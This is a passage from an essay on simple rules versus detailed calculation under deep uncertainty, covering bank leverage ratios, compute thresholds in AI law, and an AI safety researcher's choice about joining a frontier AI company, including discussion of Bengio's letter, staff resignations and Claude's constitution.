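In the earlier example, Bank A needs $2 billion under the risk-weighted rule (8% of 25) and $3 billion under the leverage rule. If it swaps $30 billion of government bonds for company loans, the leverage requirement doesn't change, but the risk-weighted one rises to $4.4 billion. Bank B needs $6.4 billion under the risk-weighted rule. If it used its own model to cut the weight on company loans to 30%, that requirement would fall to about $2.5 billion, but the leverage rule would still require $3 billion.

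So each rule limits how far banks can game the other, but Bank B's capital requirement would still fall by more than half, and a backstop set this low does little to protect against failure. Haldane and Madouros wanted the leverage ratio to count at least as much as the risk-weighted ratio, and calculated that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in the crisis.

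Buckmann and colleagues studied the accounts of 76 large banks and found some evidence for combining rules. They predicted that a bank would fail if it was below any one of three minimums, for leverage, risk-weighted capital and stable funding. The leverage ratio alone did just as well when the aim was to catch fewer than 80% of failures. When the aim was to catch more, the combination gave fewer false alarms, which matters when missing a failure is very costly.

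Regulators still disagree about how tight the leverage backstop should be. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) announced looser leverage limits for the largest American banks from April 2026, because the old ones discouraged low-risk business such as trading government bonds. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, dissented in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, saying the change would cut capital requirements at these groups' banking subsidiaries by $219 billion, or 28%, and give them more reason to game the risk weights. The requirement for the parent companies falls by only 1.4%, which the regulators expect will keep most of the capital inside the groups.

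### Compute thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers have chosen an even cruder measure for AI. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10^26.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, but a developer can estimate its training compute before training begins. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one) of training text. With 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

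6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

which is just above the EU threshold. Compute also tends to rise with capability. AI companies' own safety policies mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead, which are closer to the real concern but harder to measure.

Critics say that compute misses too much. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data and model designs can make a model more capable without more compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to build a frontier-level model below the threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or letting a smaller model compute for longer when it answers. None of the rules it compares imposes duties based on the compute a model uses to answer.

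A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow faster each year. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 1.1 × 10^24. The threshold would then cover many models that are no longer near the frontier and miss new ones as capable as those it was meant to cover.

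Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to this. According to COBALT, a law firm, amendments to the EU AI Act entered into force in July and postponed some of its deadlines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), published in October, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

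### How much carries over to AI?

The bank studies covered at most 42 failures among the largest banks, nearly all from one crisis, and the ratio that better predicted failure still differed between groups of banks. AI has had no comparable catastrophe, so nobody can calculate how many dangerous models a compute threshold of 10^25 operations would catch, or find the best cut-off as Aikman and colleagues did for leverage. The bank evidence therefore can't show where to set a compute threshold, or that compute is the right thing to measure.

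The argument for a backstop carries over to AI better, because it depends on incentives and not only on a record of failures. AI companies test their own models and lose money if they judge a model too dangerous to release, much as banks must hold more capital if they report higher risks. A simple limit that doesn't depend on a company's own tests would restrict how much risk an overly optimistic company could take.

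A bank has to satisfy the leverage rule even if its risk models give a very low estimate, whereas compute thresholds have so far mainly decided which developers have to assess their models. Suppose a threshold covers 80% of dangerous models, and the tests detect 80% of the dangerous models they examine. If regulators test only models above the threshold, they catch 64% of the dangerous ones. If they tested every model and restricted any that failed the test or exceeded the threshold, they would catch 96%, assuming the threshold and the tests err independently. That would also restrict many harmless models, and testing every model would be expensive.

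The EU Act partly fills this gap by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. OpenAI's proposal for limits on pretraining loss is closer to a leverage rule, because a lab would have to stop at the limit. However, the lab itself would judge when it understood its models well enough to continue.

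## Where does the analogy from heuristics research to AI strategy fail?

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators could count the failed banks and write new capital rules for the survivors. In AI strategy, a bad enough failure may leave nobody able to rewrite the rule. AI strategy differs in other ways from the settings where simple rules have beaten complex ones, and some of these differences matter much more than others.

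### One decision and no second try

Take-the-best became known for doing well over thousands of guesses about cities, where a wrong guess harmed nobody. The researcher will decide only once whether to join this company. Some mathematical results show that people who keep trying strategies, and keep using those that have done best, will eventually do about as well as possible. *Winning isn't enough*, an essay by AI safety researchers, gives two reasons why these results don't help in their field. Researchers can't observe the outcomes they care about, such as whether a safety technique prevented a catastrophe, so they have to rely on rough substitutes. The results also assume unlimited attempts, while some outcomes in AI may be permanent.

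People often use evidence from repeated cases to make a choice they will face only once. A patient has her appendix out once, but she can still learn a lot from the surgeon's record with other patients. In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) simulated games played once against an unfamiliar opponent, with no chance to learn. They compared ten ways of choosing a move, in games with up to 20 possible moves and up to 80% of the payoffs missing. A simple policy called Level-1 treats all the opponent's moves as equally likely, ignores the opponent's payoffs, and picks the move with the highest average payoff. It scored 27.4 on average, compared with 21.2 for playing the Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves that neither player could improve on by changing only her own. The Nash policy scored lower partly because many games had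 no such pair, and it then chose at random.

Simple rules can therefore work in one-off decisions, but Spiliopoulos and Hertwig had defined the whole population of games and could calculate how each policy did across it. The researcher has to decide which population her job offer belongs to. It could be jobs at AI companies, jobs at any company with dangerous products, or attempts to reform an organisation from the inside, and these may have very different records. *Winning isn't enough* argues that a rule's past success counts in its favour only if whatever made it work still applies. The researcher therefore needs to know why other people's choices turned out well or badly before she can use their record.

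### Choosing a rule takes the missing knowledge

Take-the-best suits problems in which the weaker cues can't outweigh a stronger one, as the psychologists Todd, Fiddick and Krauss note, but people have to recognise such problems. Suppose the company once delayed a release at its own expense, but it also has a small safety team, restricts publication and recently lost its head of safety. If the researcher stops at the delayed release because she thinks it is the best cue, she joins, but if she counts the cues, she refuses by three to one. To know which rule to use, she would need scored cases that show whether the delay outweighs the other three cues combined.

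*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* argues that a process of adaptation, such as evolution or long experience, would need astronomical computing resources to equip people with rules that guarantee even minimal rationality. The number of possible combinations suggests why, since 100 candidate rules can form 2^100 different sets, or about 10^30. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines three theories of how people think with limited resources, including the theory that they use a toolbox of heuristics. All three keep thinking manageable by shifting part of the burden elsewhere.

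Most people don't need a guarantee of finding the best rule. A shopkeeper can find a decent rule for ordering stock by trial and error, without searching 10^30 possibilities. But trial and error requires feedback, and AI strategists get little of it.

A better reply is to choose rules that need less matching to the situation. Most of the heuristics that researchers have studied in organisations suit one firm or industry, but *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* presents RDM and similar methods as exceptions. The simulated games also suggest that some rules do well in different situations. Aiming for the highest joint payoff scored 44.8 when the players' interests largely coincided, but only 3.4 when they conflicted. Level-1 scored 40.6 and 16.0. Level-1 is therefore a good choice for someone who doesn't know which kind of game she is in, at least if she cares only about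 the average score.

### When one failure is final

Average accuracy can be the wrong measure when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose one procedure makes a mistake in 1% of decisions, and any mistake is fatal, while another makes a mistake in 10% of decisions, and each one costs a little money. The first is far more accurate, but over 50 decisions it has about a 40% chance of making a fatal mistake.

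Extinction risks also combine in an unusual way, because humanity has to survive all of them. If the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and one with a 40% chance. Raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance of survival becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

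They tested whether people see this. In three versions of the experiment, a total of 2,072 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three possible disasters. The participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that chance. The best division depends on a ratio:

chance of surviving the disaster ÷ how much the whole budget would raise that chance

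A disaster deserves more money when its ratio is lower. Participants sensibly gave more to disasters where money could do more, but they gave too little to those that humanity was least likely to survive. They also spread the money too evenly. Their divisions averaged 1.03 in the first version on a measure of spread where an equal three-way split scores 1.10, compared with 0.83 for the best divisions. In another version, Elga and colleagues stated how many times full funding would multiply each chance of survival, which is closely related to the ratio. This information didn't help, and 59% of the people who took that version failed a check question and were excluded.

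A simple rule could have done better than the participants did. Elga and colleagues could imitate the participants fairly well with a formula that gives one weight to the chance of survival and another to how much money can do. The weights that fitted the participants best were 0.97 and 2.39, respectively. With weights of 3.63 and 2.98, the same formula came close to the best divisions (a correlation of 0.87). But somebody would first have to work out the right answers to set those weights.

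The participants had all the probabilities, so the experiment tests decisions under known risk. Deep uncertainty can reverse the advice. Suppose the chances of surviving two dangers are now 10% and 60%, and a budget can add 30 percentage points to either one.

| Spending | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|
| Everything on the 10% danger | 40% × 60% = 24% |
| Half on each | 25% × 75% = 18.75% |
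| Everything on the 60% danger | 10% × 90% = 9% |

A funder who knows the probabilities should spend everything on the 10% danger. But if she can't tell which danger is which, betting on one gives her 24% or 9%, an average of 16.5%, and she does better with an equal split. She should concentrate her money only if she can identify the worse danger more than 65% of the time. Investors who had to estimate also did well with equal division, while those with perfect hindsight did badly with it.

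The participants were also ordinary members of the public. The experiment assumed that the last dollar spent on a project helps as much as the first, but when returns diminish, spreading money is less of a mistake. The fact that survival chances multiply also hardly matters if every danger is small. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 97% and 99%, raising the first by one percentage point makes the overall chance 97.02%, and raising the second makes it 97%. The lesson therefore applies mainly to people who think at least one catastrophe is fairly likely.

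Someone worried about an irreversible failure can still compare simple and complex procedures, but should score them by how often they avoid disaster. A rule that is mediocre on average may then score higher.

### Rivals who know the rule

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Spiliopoulos and Hertwig quote, doubted that simple rules would work against intelligent opponents: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." By contrast, someone who uses take-the-best to judge which of two cities has more people has no opponent trying to mislead them.

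Suppose an inspector can visit one of an AI company's two data centres each month and always visits the larger one. If the company knows this, it can run a forbidden training project in the smaller one, and she will never find it. If she tosses a coin each month to choose which one to visit, she has an even chance of finding the project on each visit.

The simulated games partly support Sterelny. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also tested each policy against the opponent that lowered its score most. When the players' interests conflicted, Level-1 dropped from 16.0 to −23.5, below the −15.3 for choosing at random. The best policy in this test, with a score of 3.8, was another simple rule, which picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. More elaborate reasoning did not reliably prevent large losses. A policy that chooses the best response to a Level-1 opponent dropped to −39.1, though the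 next more elaborate one dropped only to −2.1. In games with little conflict, Level-1 scored best even when each policy faced its worst opponent.

Even the worst opponents in these simulations followed fixed policies. A government or rival company can study a rule for months and then change its behaviour, as banks did when regulators changed the capital rules. The simulations therefore probably understate the danger of a predictable rule in a conflict. But calculation can be predictable too, so a company might keep improving its offer to the researcher.

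Being predictable can also be an advantage. The inspector should keep her route secret but announce the penalty for forbidden training, because the penalty deters companies only if they expect her to impose it. Whether to publish a rule depends on what others would do with the information, and AI companies and governments have both shared and conflicting interests.

### Do heuristics escape cluelessness?

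A rule can do more harm than good even if nobody exploits it. If DiGiovanni is right about unawareness, people can't tell which actions have better consequences overall. Thorstad and Mogensen hope that heuristics can still guide decisions, since people may know how to decide without knowing which option is best. DiGiovanni replies that a heuristic's support for an option doesn't explain why the option is better. Someone who cares about total consequences still needs a reason to think that the heuristic tends to favour options with better total consequences.

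He has a point. If the researcher takes the job because the two colleagues she trusts most would take it, she relies on their view of the consequences, and they can't foresee the far future either. Her rule is quick to apply, but it still depends on guesswork. Thorstad and Mogensen make a stronger case about effort. If another month of thought would not improve her decision, she has a good reason to stop thinking, whichever option she then picks.

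Some people respond that even if DiGiovanni is right, his argument doesn't rank any other action above the one they already prefer, so they may as well carry on. Others object that the argument removes their reason for preferring that action. Whichever response is right, it applies equally to people who follow rules and people who calculate.

A commenter on *Winning isn't enough*, Lukas, suggested a more promising response. People may be able to rank plans even when they can't rank the actions in them. In one version of his idea, an adviser has no idea whether donations to AI safety research do good overall. She is about to read a report that is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging. She could recommend giving $1,000 whatever it says, or $2,000 if it is encouraging and nothing if it isn't. Suppose a dollar does v + d units of good after an encouraging report and v − d after a discouraging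 one, where d is positive and v may be positive or negative. On average, the two plans are worth

fixed plan: 1,000v
responsive plan: 0.5 × 2,000 × (v + d) = 1,000v + 1,000d

The responsive plan is better by 1,000d, whatever v is, which favors rules that respond to evidence over those that ignore it. But if the adviser can't put a precise probability on an encouraging report, she can't be sure that both plans give away the same amount on average. Reading the report may also have side effects, so she may still be unable to compare the responsive plan with not reading the report at all.

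*Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) describes some of the best replies among 76 essays. The winner argued that people can rule out some options even if they can't rank the rest. Suppose joining the company is worth 10 if safety staff restrain it and −10 if they only make it look respectable, while campaigning against it is worth −10 in the first case and 10 in the second. A half-hearted compromise is worth −2 in either case. The researcher can't say that joining beats the compromise, or that campaigning does. But tossing a coin to choose between joining and campaigning is worth 0 on average in both cases, so the compromise is a mistake.

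One judge found this too weak to guide a choice between the remaining options. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI lab might be the best option under one reasonable set of probabilities but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who tied for second place, proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option. One of his formulas, for options whose expected values are ranges, is

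strength = difference between the midpoints ÷ sum of the half-widths

If joining is worth between −2 and 6 and staying between −1 and 1, the midpoints are 2 and 0 and the half-widths are 4 and 1. The strength is (2 − 0) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.4 in favour of joining, even though the ranges overlap. But if the lower end for joining were −7, its midpoint would be −0.5 and the formula would slightly favour staying. A judge objected that the ends of such ranges are too vague to pin down in practice.

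Another group of replies, known as bracketing, involves ignoring the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. This is close to a heuristic, but it requires choosing which consequences to group together. For example, a donation to a malaria charity may benefit some people in the far future and harm others. A donor who considers each person separately may again find reasons for and against donating that they can't weigh.

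The three judges did not significantly change their minds. One was DiGiovanni, and another was Mogensen, who co-wrote the defence of heuristics. Unless one of these replies succeeds, unawareness is as much of a problem for a rule justified by its total consequences as for a calculation. Rules and calculations both do better when the aim is narrower.

### How much modelling does a decision deserve?

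Even Thorstad and Mogensen don't recommend simple procedures for everything. They describe three decisions in which they think it is fairly clear how to proceed.

| Decision | Evidence to gather | What to model |
|---|---|---|
| How to give away $1 billion | A lot, covering many options | Long-term effects in detail for projects aimed at the far future, and mainly short- and medium-term effects for others, such as work on global health |
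| How to give away $500 | Some, if no larger organisation can make the decision | The same effects, but roughly |
| Whether to get out of bed | None | Short-term effects only, and roughly |

They explain the differences with seven factors. Three concern whether extra effort is worthwhile: how much the procedure costs, how predictable the long-term effects are, and how much is at stake. A model that costs $5 million and improves the use of $1 billion by 1% gains $10 million, twice its cost. The same improvement to a $500 donation is worth $5, which would pay for at most a few minutes of someone's time.

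The other four concern mistakes that a detailed model can introduce even if it takes no effort to build. It may need many variables, extra assumptions to connect them, and inputs that analysts may estimate with a bias. Analysts may also have no way to test the model. For example, to estimate how many people a project to prevent extinction could save, an analyst may need the future population, which could depend on the speed of space travel and the density of nearby planets. She can't check her figures against anything similar.

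The three cases suggest that deep uncertainty alone does not justify using simple rules. The person with a billion dollars and the person in bed are both deeply uncertain about the far future, but Thorstad and Mogensen advise the first to build detailed models and the second to decide quickly. They think funders with large resources can "probably" do better by modelling the long-term effects of projects designed to influence the far future.

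Their case for this is less secure than their case for getting out of bed quickly. They start from intuitions about the three decisions, and raising the stakes doesn't change the last four factors. A model of the year 2500 is just as hard to test when it guides a billion dollars as when it guides $500. A large funder can pay for better data and several independent teams, which should reduce some errors, but the teams may still share a wrong assumption. High stakes therefore justify more investigation, but not always a more complicated model.

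The researcher's decision falls between the $500 and the $1 billion. It justifies weeks of enquiries and a calculation of the effects she can learn something about. If she modelled how her job might affect the next thousand years, she would probably learn more about her assumptions than about the job.

### Testing procedures before trusting them

Two lessons from heuristics research do apply to AI strategy. The first is to distrust complexity that nobody can test, though a short rule can be just as untested. Thorstad and Mogensen give the example of a model that predicts how many miles a car will last. Adding the driver's weight would probably make the predictions worse, and the analyst could discover this by checking them against new cars. Without new cases to check, she can't tell whether an extra variable has helped, so she should want a better reason for including it than that it might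 matter.

The other lesson is to compare procedures by how they perform instead of assuming that the more thorough one is better. For forecasting, DiGiovanni suggests testing several methods in fields that differ in how often people have discovered a new consideration that changed their view of what to do. Researchers could then see which methods hold up best as such discoveries become more common. This would be better evidence for AI strategy than a test on city sizes, though the far future might still be unlike any field they could study.

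Funders could run smaller tests now. A foundation could randomly assign applications between two halves of its staff, one using a checklist and the other making detailed estimates. After two years, it could compare how many of each group's chosen projects had produced results that other researchers used. That wouldn't show which method does more to prevent a catastrophe, but if the staff making detailed estimates chose no better than those using the checklist, the foundation would have less reason to trust such estimates on questions it can't score.

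## Which firm personal rules does deep uncertainty support for people working on AI?

Nobody has run such a test on the rules that people working on AI set for themselves. But some of those rules are much older than AI, and people have seen for centuries what happens when someone breaks them. "Do not deceive", "do not break the law" and "do not take drastic steps alone" are general constraints, which apply in any line of work. Strategic rules are made for AI in particular. They include the researcher's rule against working for a frontier developer, a rule against publishing results that speed up AI capabilities, and a rule to resign if one's employer crosses a line chosen in advance.

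The judgements in the table are rough, since nobody has measured any of this. A wrong exception means breaking the rule when keeping it would have been better, and a wrong refusal means keeping it when breaking it would have been better.

| Rule | Past cases | Cost of a wrong exception | Cost of a wrong refusal | Ease of telling whether someone kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive | Countless | High, because people stop believing later warnings | Usually low, because silence and open argument remain possible | Fairly easy for lies, harder for misleading hints |
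| Do not break the law | Countless | High, and colleagues often share it | Usually low, but high if the law protects wrongdoing | Fairly easy |
| Do not take drastic steps alone | Many, in politics and business | High and often permanent | Low if there is time to consult, high in an emergency | Moderate, because people disagree about what is drastic |
| Do not work at a frontier developer | Perhaps hundreds of people, with almost no scored outcomes | Unknown | Unknown | Very easy |
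| Do not publish what speeds up capabilities | Many papers, but few traced effects | Permanent, but small if others would soon have found the result | Other safety researchers lose a useful result | Hard |
| Resign if the company crosses a stated line | A few | She lends her name to conduct she had ruled out | The company loses a critic | Easy if the line is an event, hard if it is a judgement |

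The general constraints have a longer track record and rule out very little. Someone who won't lie about a model's dangers can still describe them truthfully, and someone who won't steal a company's files can still resign and complain to a regulator. There are exceptions, such as Hare's lie to the border guards, but most people in office jobs will seldom face one.

The record omits lies that nobody discovered, so it probably makes deception look less useful than it is. But this casts more doubt on the size of the penalty for deception than on its existence, and a field that depends on outsiders believing its warnings has a lot to lose by deceiving them.

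Simple arithmetic also supports the constraint against acting alone. Suppose ten employees could each leak a model's design, hoping that the publicity would force their company to stop. The leak would in fact do harm, but each employee has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If the ten agree to act only when at least three are in favour, the chance drops to 7%. This agreement would seldom block a good leak, because if leaking would help and each employee had an even chance of seeing this, at least three would be in favour about 95% of the time.

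The rule against taking jobs at frontier AI companies is the strategic rule whose compliance is easiest to check, but it could still be wrong. The rule about publishing is hard to apply, because a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably makes them both safer and easier to sell. Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too "purist" about safety work that might speed up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides.

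The general constraints rule out too little to settle a choice like the researcher's. People can be honest and law-abiding whether they work for a frontier developer or refuse to.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's AI possible, published an open letter to researchers at the frontier companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also admits that he long played down the dangers of his own research because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

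Bengio's advice is a rule in form, covering everyone who puts safety first, whatever their job. Most of his support for it is an estimate that these people achieve too little where they are and would achieve more elsewhere. His firmer statement, that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, would also rule out LawZero if taken literally, because no project to build safer AI, including the non-profit he founded, has a zero chance of going wrong. LawZero is also hiring, which gives him an interest in people following his advice. His admission that he talked himself out of worrying is better evidence for a rule. If a scientist of his standing could do that, people with a large salary at stake may see many exceptions that aren't real.

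Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, after three years of research on how to train AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway on the theory that no rival would be as careful. His judgement is also an estimate, but an easier one than a safety researcher has to make, because he helped to build the models. His departure therefore took some labour out of the race, and he had less safety work to weigh against that.

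Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior staff are more worried. People can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to stay, because the size of the risk doesn't show whether one person's presence raises or lowers it.

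Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers inside the companies think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He joined METR to assess the companies from outside, because he doubts the public will support restraint while it can't see what the companies are doing. There he can examine frontier models without helping to build them, but the companies may limit what he can publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment.

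People who estimate only their own impact can also miss what they could achieve together. Suppose each safety researcher who leaves a company does 1 unit of harm by weakening its safety work, and the government steps in only if 40 leave at once, doing 100 units of good. Forty researchers leaving together would do 60 units of good on balance, yet each could correctly calculate that she should stay because leaving alone does harm. A shared rule could solve this problem, but nobody knows whether the number needed is 40 or 4,000, or whether any government would respond. Bengio's call therefore still depends on an estimate of how many people will answer it.

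Staff have also tried acting together without leaving. In July, employees of frontier companies published a letter asking for tools that could slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's. People give up far less by signing a letter than by resigning, so more will do it, but signing is weaker evidence that they mean it.

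### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy. He thinks technology like Anthropic's has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined because he thought he was unusually well suited to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model.

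His public account is mostly an estimate. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, because it can do useful things that only a frontier company can, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and telling governments about it. He is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse about an industry without Anthropic, but notes that the company's staff would then be doing something else, perhaps something more useful. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic making large commercial sacrifices.

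Carlsmith also considers a rule against working for harmful institutions, on the grounds that someone who joins one should expect, as a first approximation, to add to the harm. He allows exceptions for people whose own work counteracts the harm, but wonders whether such an exception fits the general policy he would have chosen before knowing the details of his case. He doesn't fully work this out, and relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that several people he knows, including Hubinger, are right to work where they do. This intuition is weak evidence, because people seldom conclude that their friends are doing wrong and nobody has evaluated those careers.

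One reader commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied that Carlsmith gives the objections less weight. Neither could point to an outcome that would settle the disagreement.

On LessWrong, where *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* also appeared, commenters argued over a narrower rule, that of refusing shares in the company. One asked why Carlsmith would accept them when his work might lead him to conclude that the company's models were unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that they rarely thought about the value of their own shares when they argued for costly safety measures. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real, but said the money could pay for donations, his own projects and his family's needs. He decided to accept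 the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

There is stronger support for refusing shares than for refusing the job. Courts and audit firms have long dealt with people judging matters in which they have a financial stake, and many forbid it. The rule is also easy to check, and it leaves the person free to do the work. It would not remove every bias, since a salary also creates one. Some commenters thought that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing distorts judgement more than shares do. Refusing shares can also be expensive, especially for someone who would have given most of the money away.

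### Can people design a good rule for a new problem?

Every strategic rule starts without a track record, so lacking one can't be a decisive objection to a rule. *Ethical Design Patterns*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, compares ethical rules to the standard patterns programmers use to keep large software understandable. Property rights, for example, let someone buy tea without upsetting anyone else's plans, so she can predict the result. Attempts to influence a whole society are much harder to predict, and the essay argues that efforts to reduce AI risk have backfired fairly often. It also argues that people can design rules that make such problems more manageable.

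Her main example is drunk driving. Mothers Against Drunk Driving spread phrases such as "Friends don't let friends drive drunk", which made it easier to take a friend's keys without a quarrel. The idea of a designated driver answered the objection that people still had to get home. She calls this a bridging heuristic, a rule that lets people respect two principles that would otherwise conflict. An older example is the Jewish rule that people should break the Sabbath to save a life.

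She would like people to accept that AI companies probably shouldn't build something that most experts think has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. Many people hesitate because they also fear giving governments central control of technology, or losing inventions that could save billions of lives. She thinks campaigners who override these concerns will make enemies and may help people who use safety as an excuse to gain power. She hopes someone will find a way to reconcile the two views, but doesn't offer a finished one.

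In the comments, Wei Dai objected that people agreed to act against cigarettes, leaded petrol and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer only after these had done a lot of visible damage. He doubts that better-designed rules would have helped much, because the main obstacles were a lack of undeniable evidence and industries that profited from delay. The author replied that a rule against dangerous AI conflicts with other principles in ways that protecting the ozone layer did not. That may be true, but it doesn't show that removing the conflict would be enough.

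Another commenter, PoignardAzur, called the essay's examples "just-so stories" about why the author's preferred policies are right. This is largely fair, because she chose her successes after the fact and didn't count the well-phrased rules that failed. One of her successes is "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and its best-known follower was the founder of FTX. Someone else objected that heuristics always have exceptions and that people have to be wrong only once for AI to kill everyone, but calculations can also be wrong.

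For the researcher, the most important objection is that a heuristic should tell a person what to do. "Friends don't let friends drive drunk" does this, while "we shouldn't let companies build it" is mostly about what other people should do. Bengio and Carlsmith could both accept the rule about a 10% chance of extinction, yet Bengio tells people to leave the companies and Carlsmith joined one. Another comment suggests an argument for leaving. Outsiders may not believe experts who warn of extinction but keep building AI, so stopping makes their warnings more credible.

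A rule about jobs at frontier AI companies would need to reconcile "don't help to build something that may kill everyone" with "don't leave it to people who care less". One possibility is to move to METR, as Benton did. Another is to work at a frontier company only on terms that leave a person free to say publicly what she thinks.

### Bright lines for Claude

Carlsmith became a lead author of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Claude should behave and deals with the same choice between rules and judgement. It generally favours judgement, on the grounds that Claude is capable enough to use it, much like an experienced professional. It also warns that a narrow rule could teach the model the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when users talk about their feelings, even when this wouldn't help them,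 Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user.

They think clear rules make most sense under any of three conditions:

- mistakes would be so costly that people need to be able to predict and check the behaviour
- individual judgement may not be reliable enough
- without a firm commitment, others would have an incentive to manipulate the decision-maker

Claude has a few "hard constraints", which Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes as bright lines for especially high-stakes behaviour. Askell and colleagues also want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. The main reason for these firm rules, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that the attempt to give Claude good values might fail.

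The researcher's rule against frontier jobs meets at least the last two conditions, because she is biased and the company can keep improving its offer. But the conditions are about how firmly to hold a rule, and a badly chosen rule could meet all of them, so she would still need a reason to think that most frontier jobs do harm. "Do not deceive" meets the same conditions, and there is already reason to think that most deception does harm.

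Her situation also differs from Claude's in scale. Anthropic can test a bright line on a very large number of conversations and revise it if it works badly, while she will get too few offers to test hers. Anthropic also doesn't apply a bright line to itself. Askell and colleagues call its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet" that safety-focused companies should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway. Bengio and Coxon dispute that estimate.

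### A mixed procedure for the job offer

The researcher can keep the general constraints firm and be more willing to revise her strategic rule. She won't mislead the public about the company, leak its secrets on her own initiative, or sign anything that forbids her to criticise it. Anthropic used to have secret agreements that forbade such criticism, but Carlsmith reports that it has dropped them.

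Her bright line then becomes a default. She declines frontier jobs unless the work is on safety, the company agrees in writing that she may publish her views on AI risk, the university holds her post open for a year, and she can take her pay without shares. The publishing condition is realistic, since Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. A job like Coxon's isn't safety work, so she would refuse it without calculating anything.

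If an offer meets all the conditions, she estimates whether it is worth accepting. Her earlier enquiries favoured a good company over a bad one by a ratio of 3.5. If only one frontier company in ten is good, that is far short of the 12.5 she needed for a permanent job. But the conditions reduce both what she can gain, because she would have less time to achieve anything, and what she can lose, because she could leave a bad company and criticise it. Suppose she would gain 12 from a one-year job at a good company and lose 4 at a bad one. With odds of 9 to 1 against the company being good, she now needs a ratio of only 9 × (4 ÷ 12) = 3, so she should accept. If the loss were 5, she would need 3.75 and should refuse.

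The decision is close, and she is rewriting her rule while considering an offer, which is when she has most reason to distrust herself. So she should ask a colleague who opposes such jobs to judge whether the new conditions are strict enough and whether this offer meets them. If she can't convince him, she should apply her old rule to this offer and use the new version from the next one.

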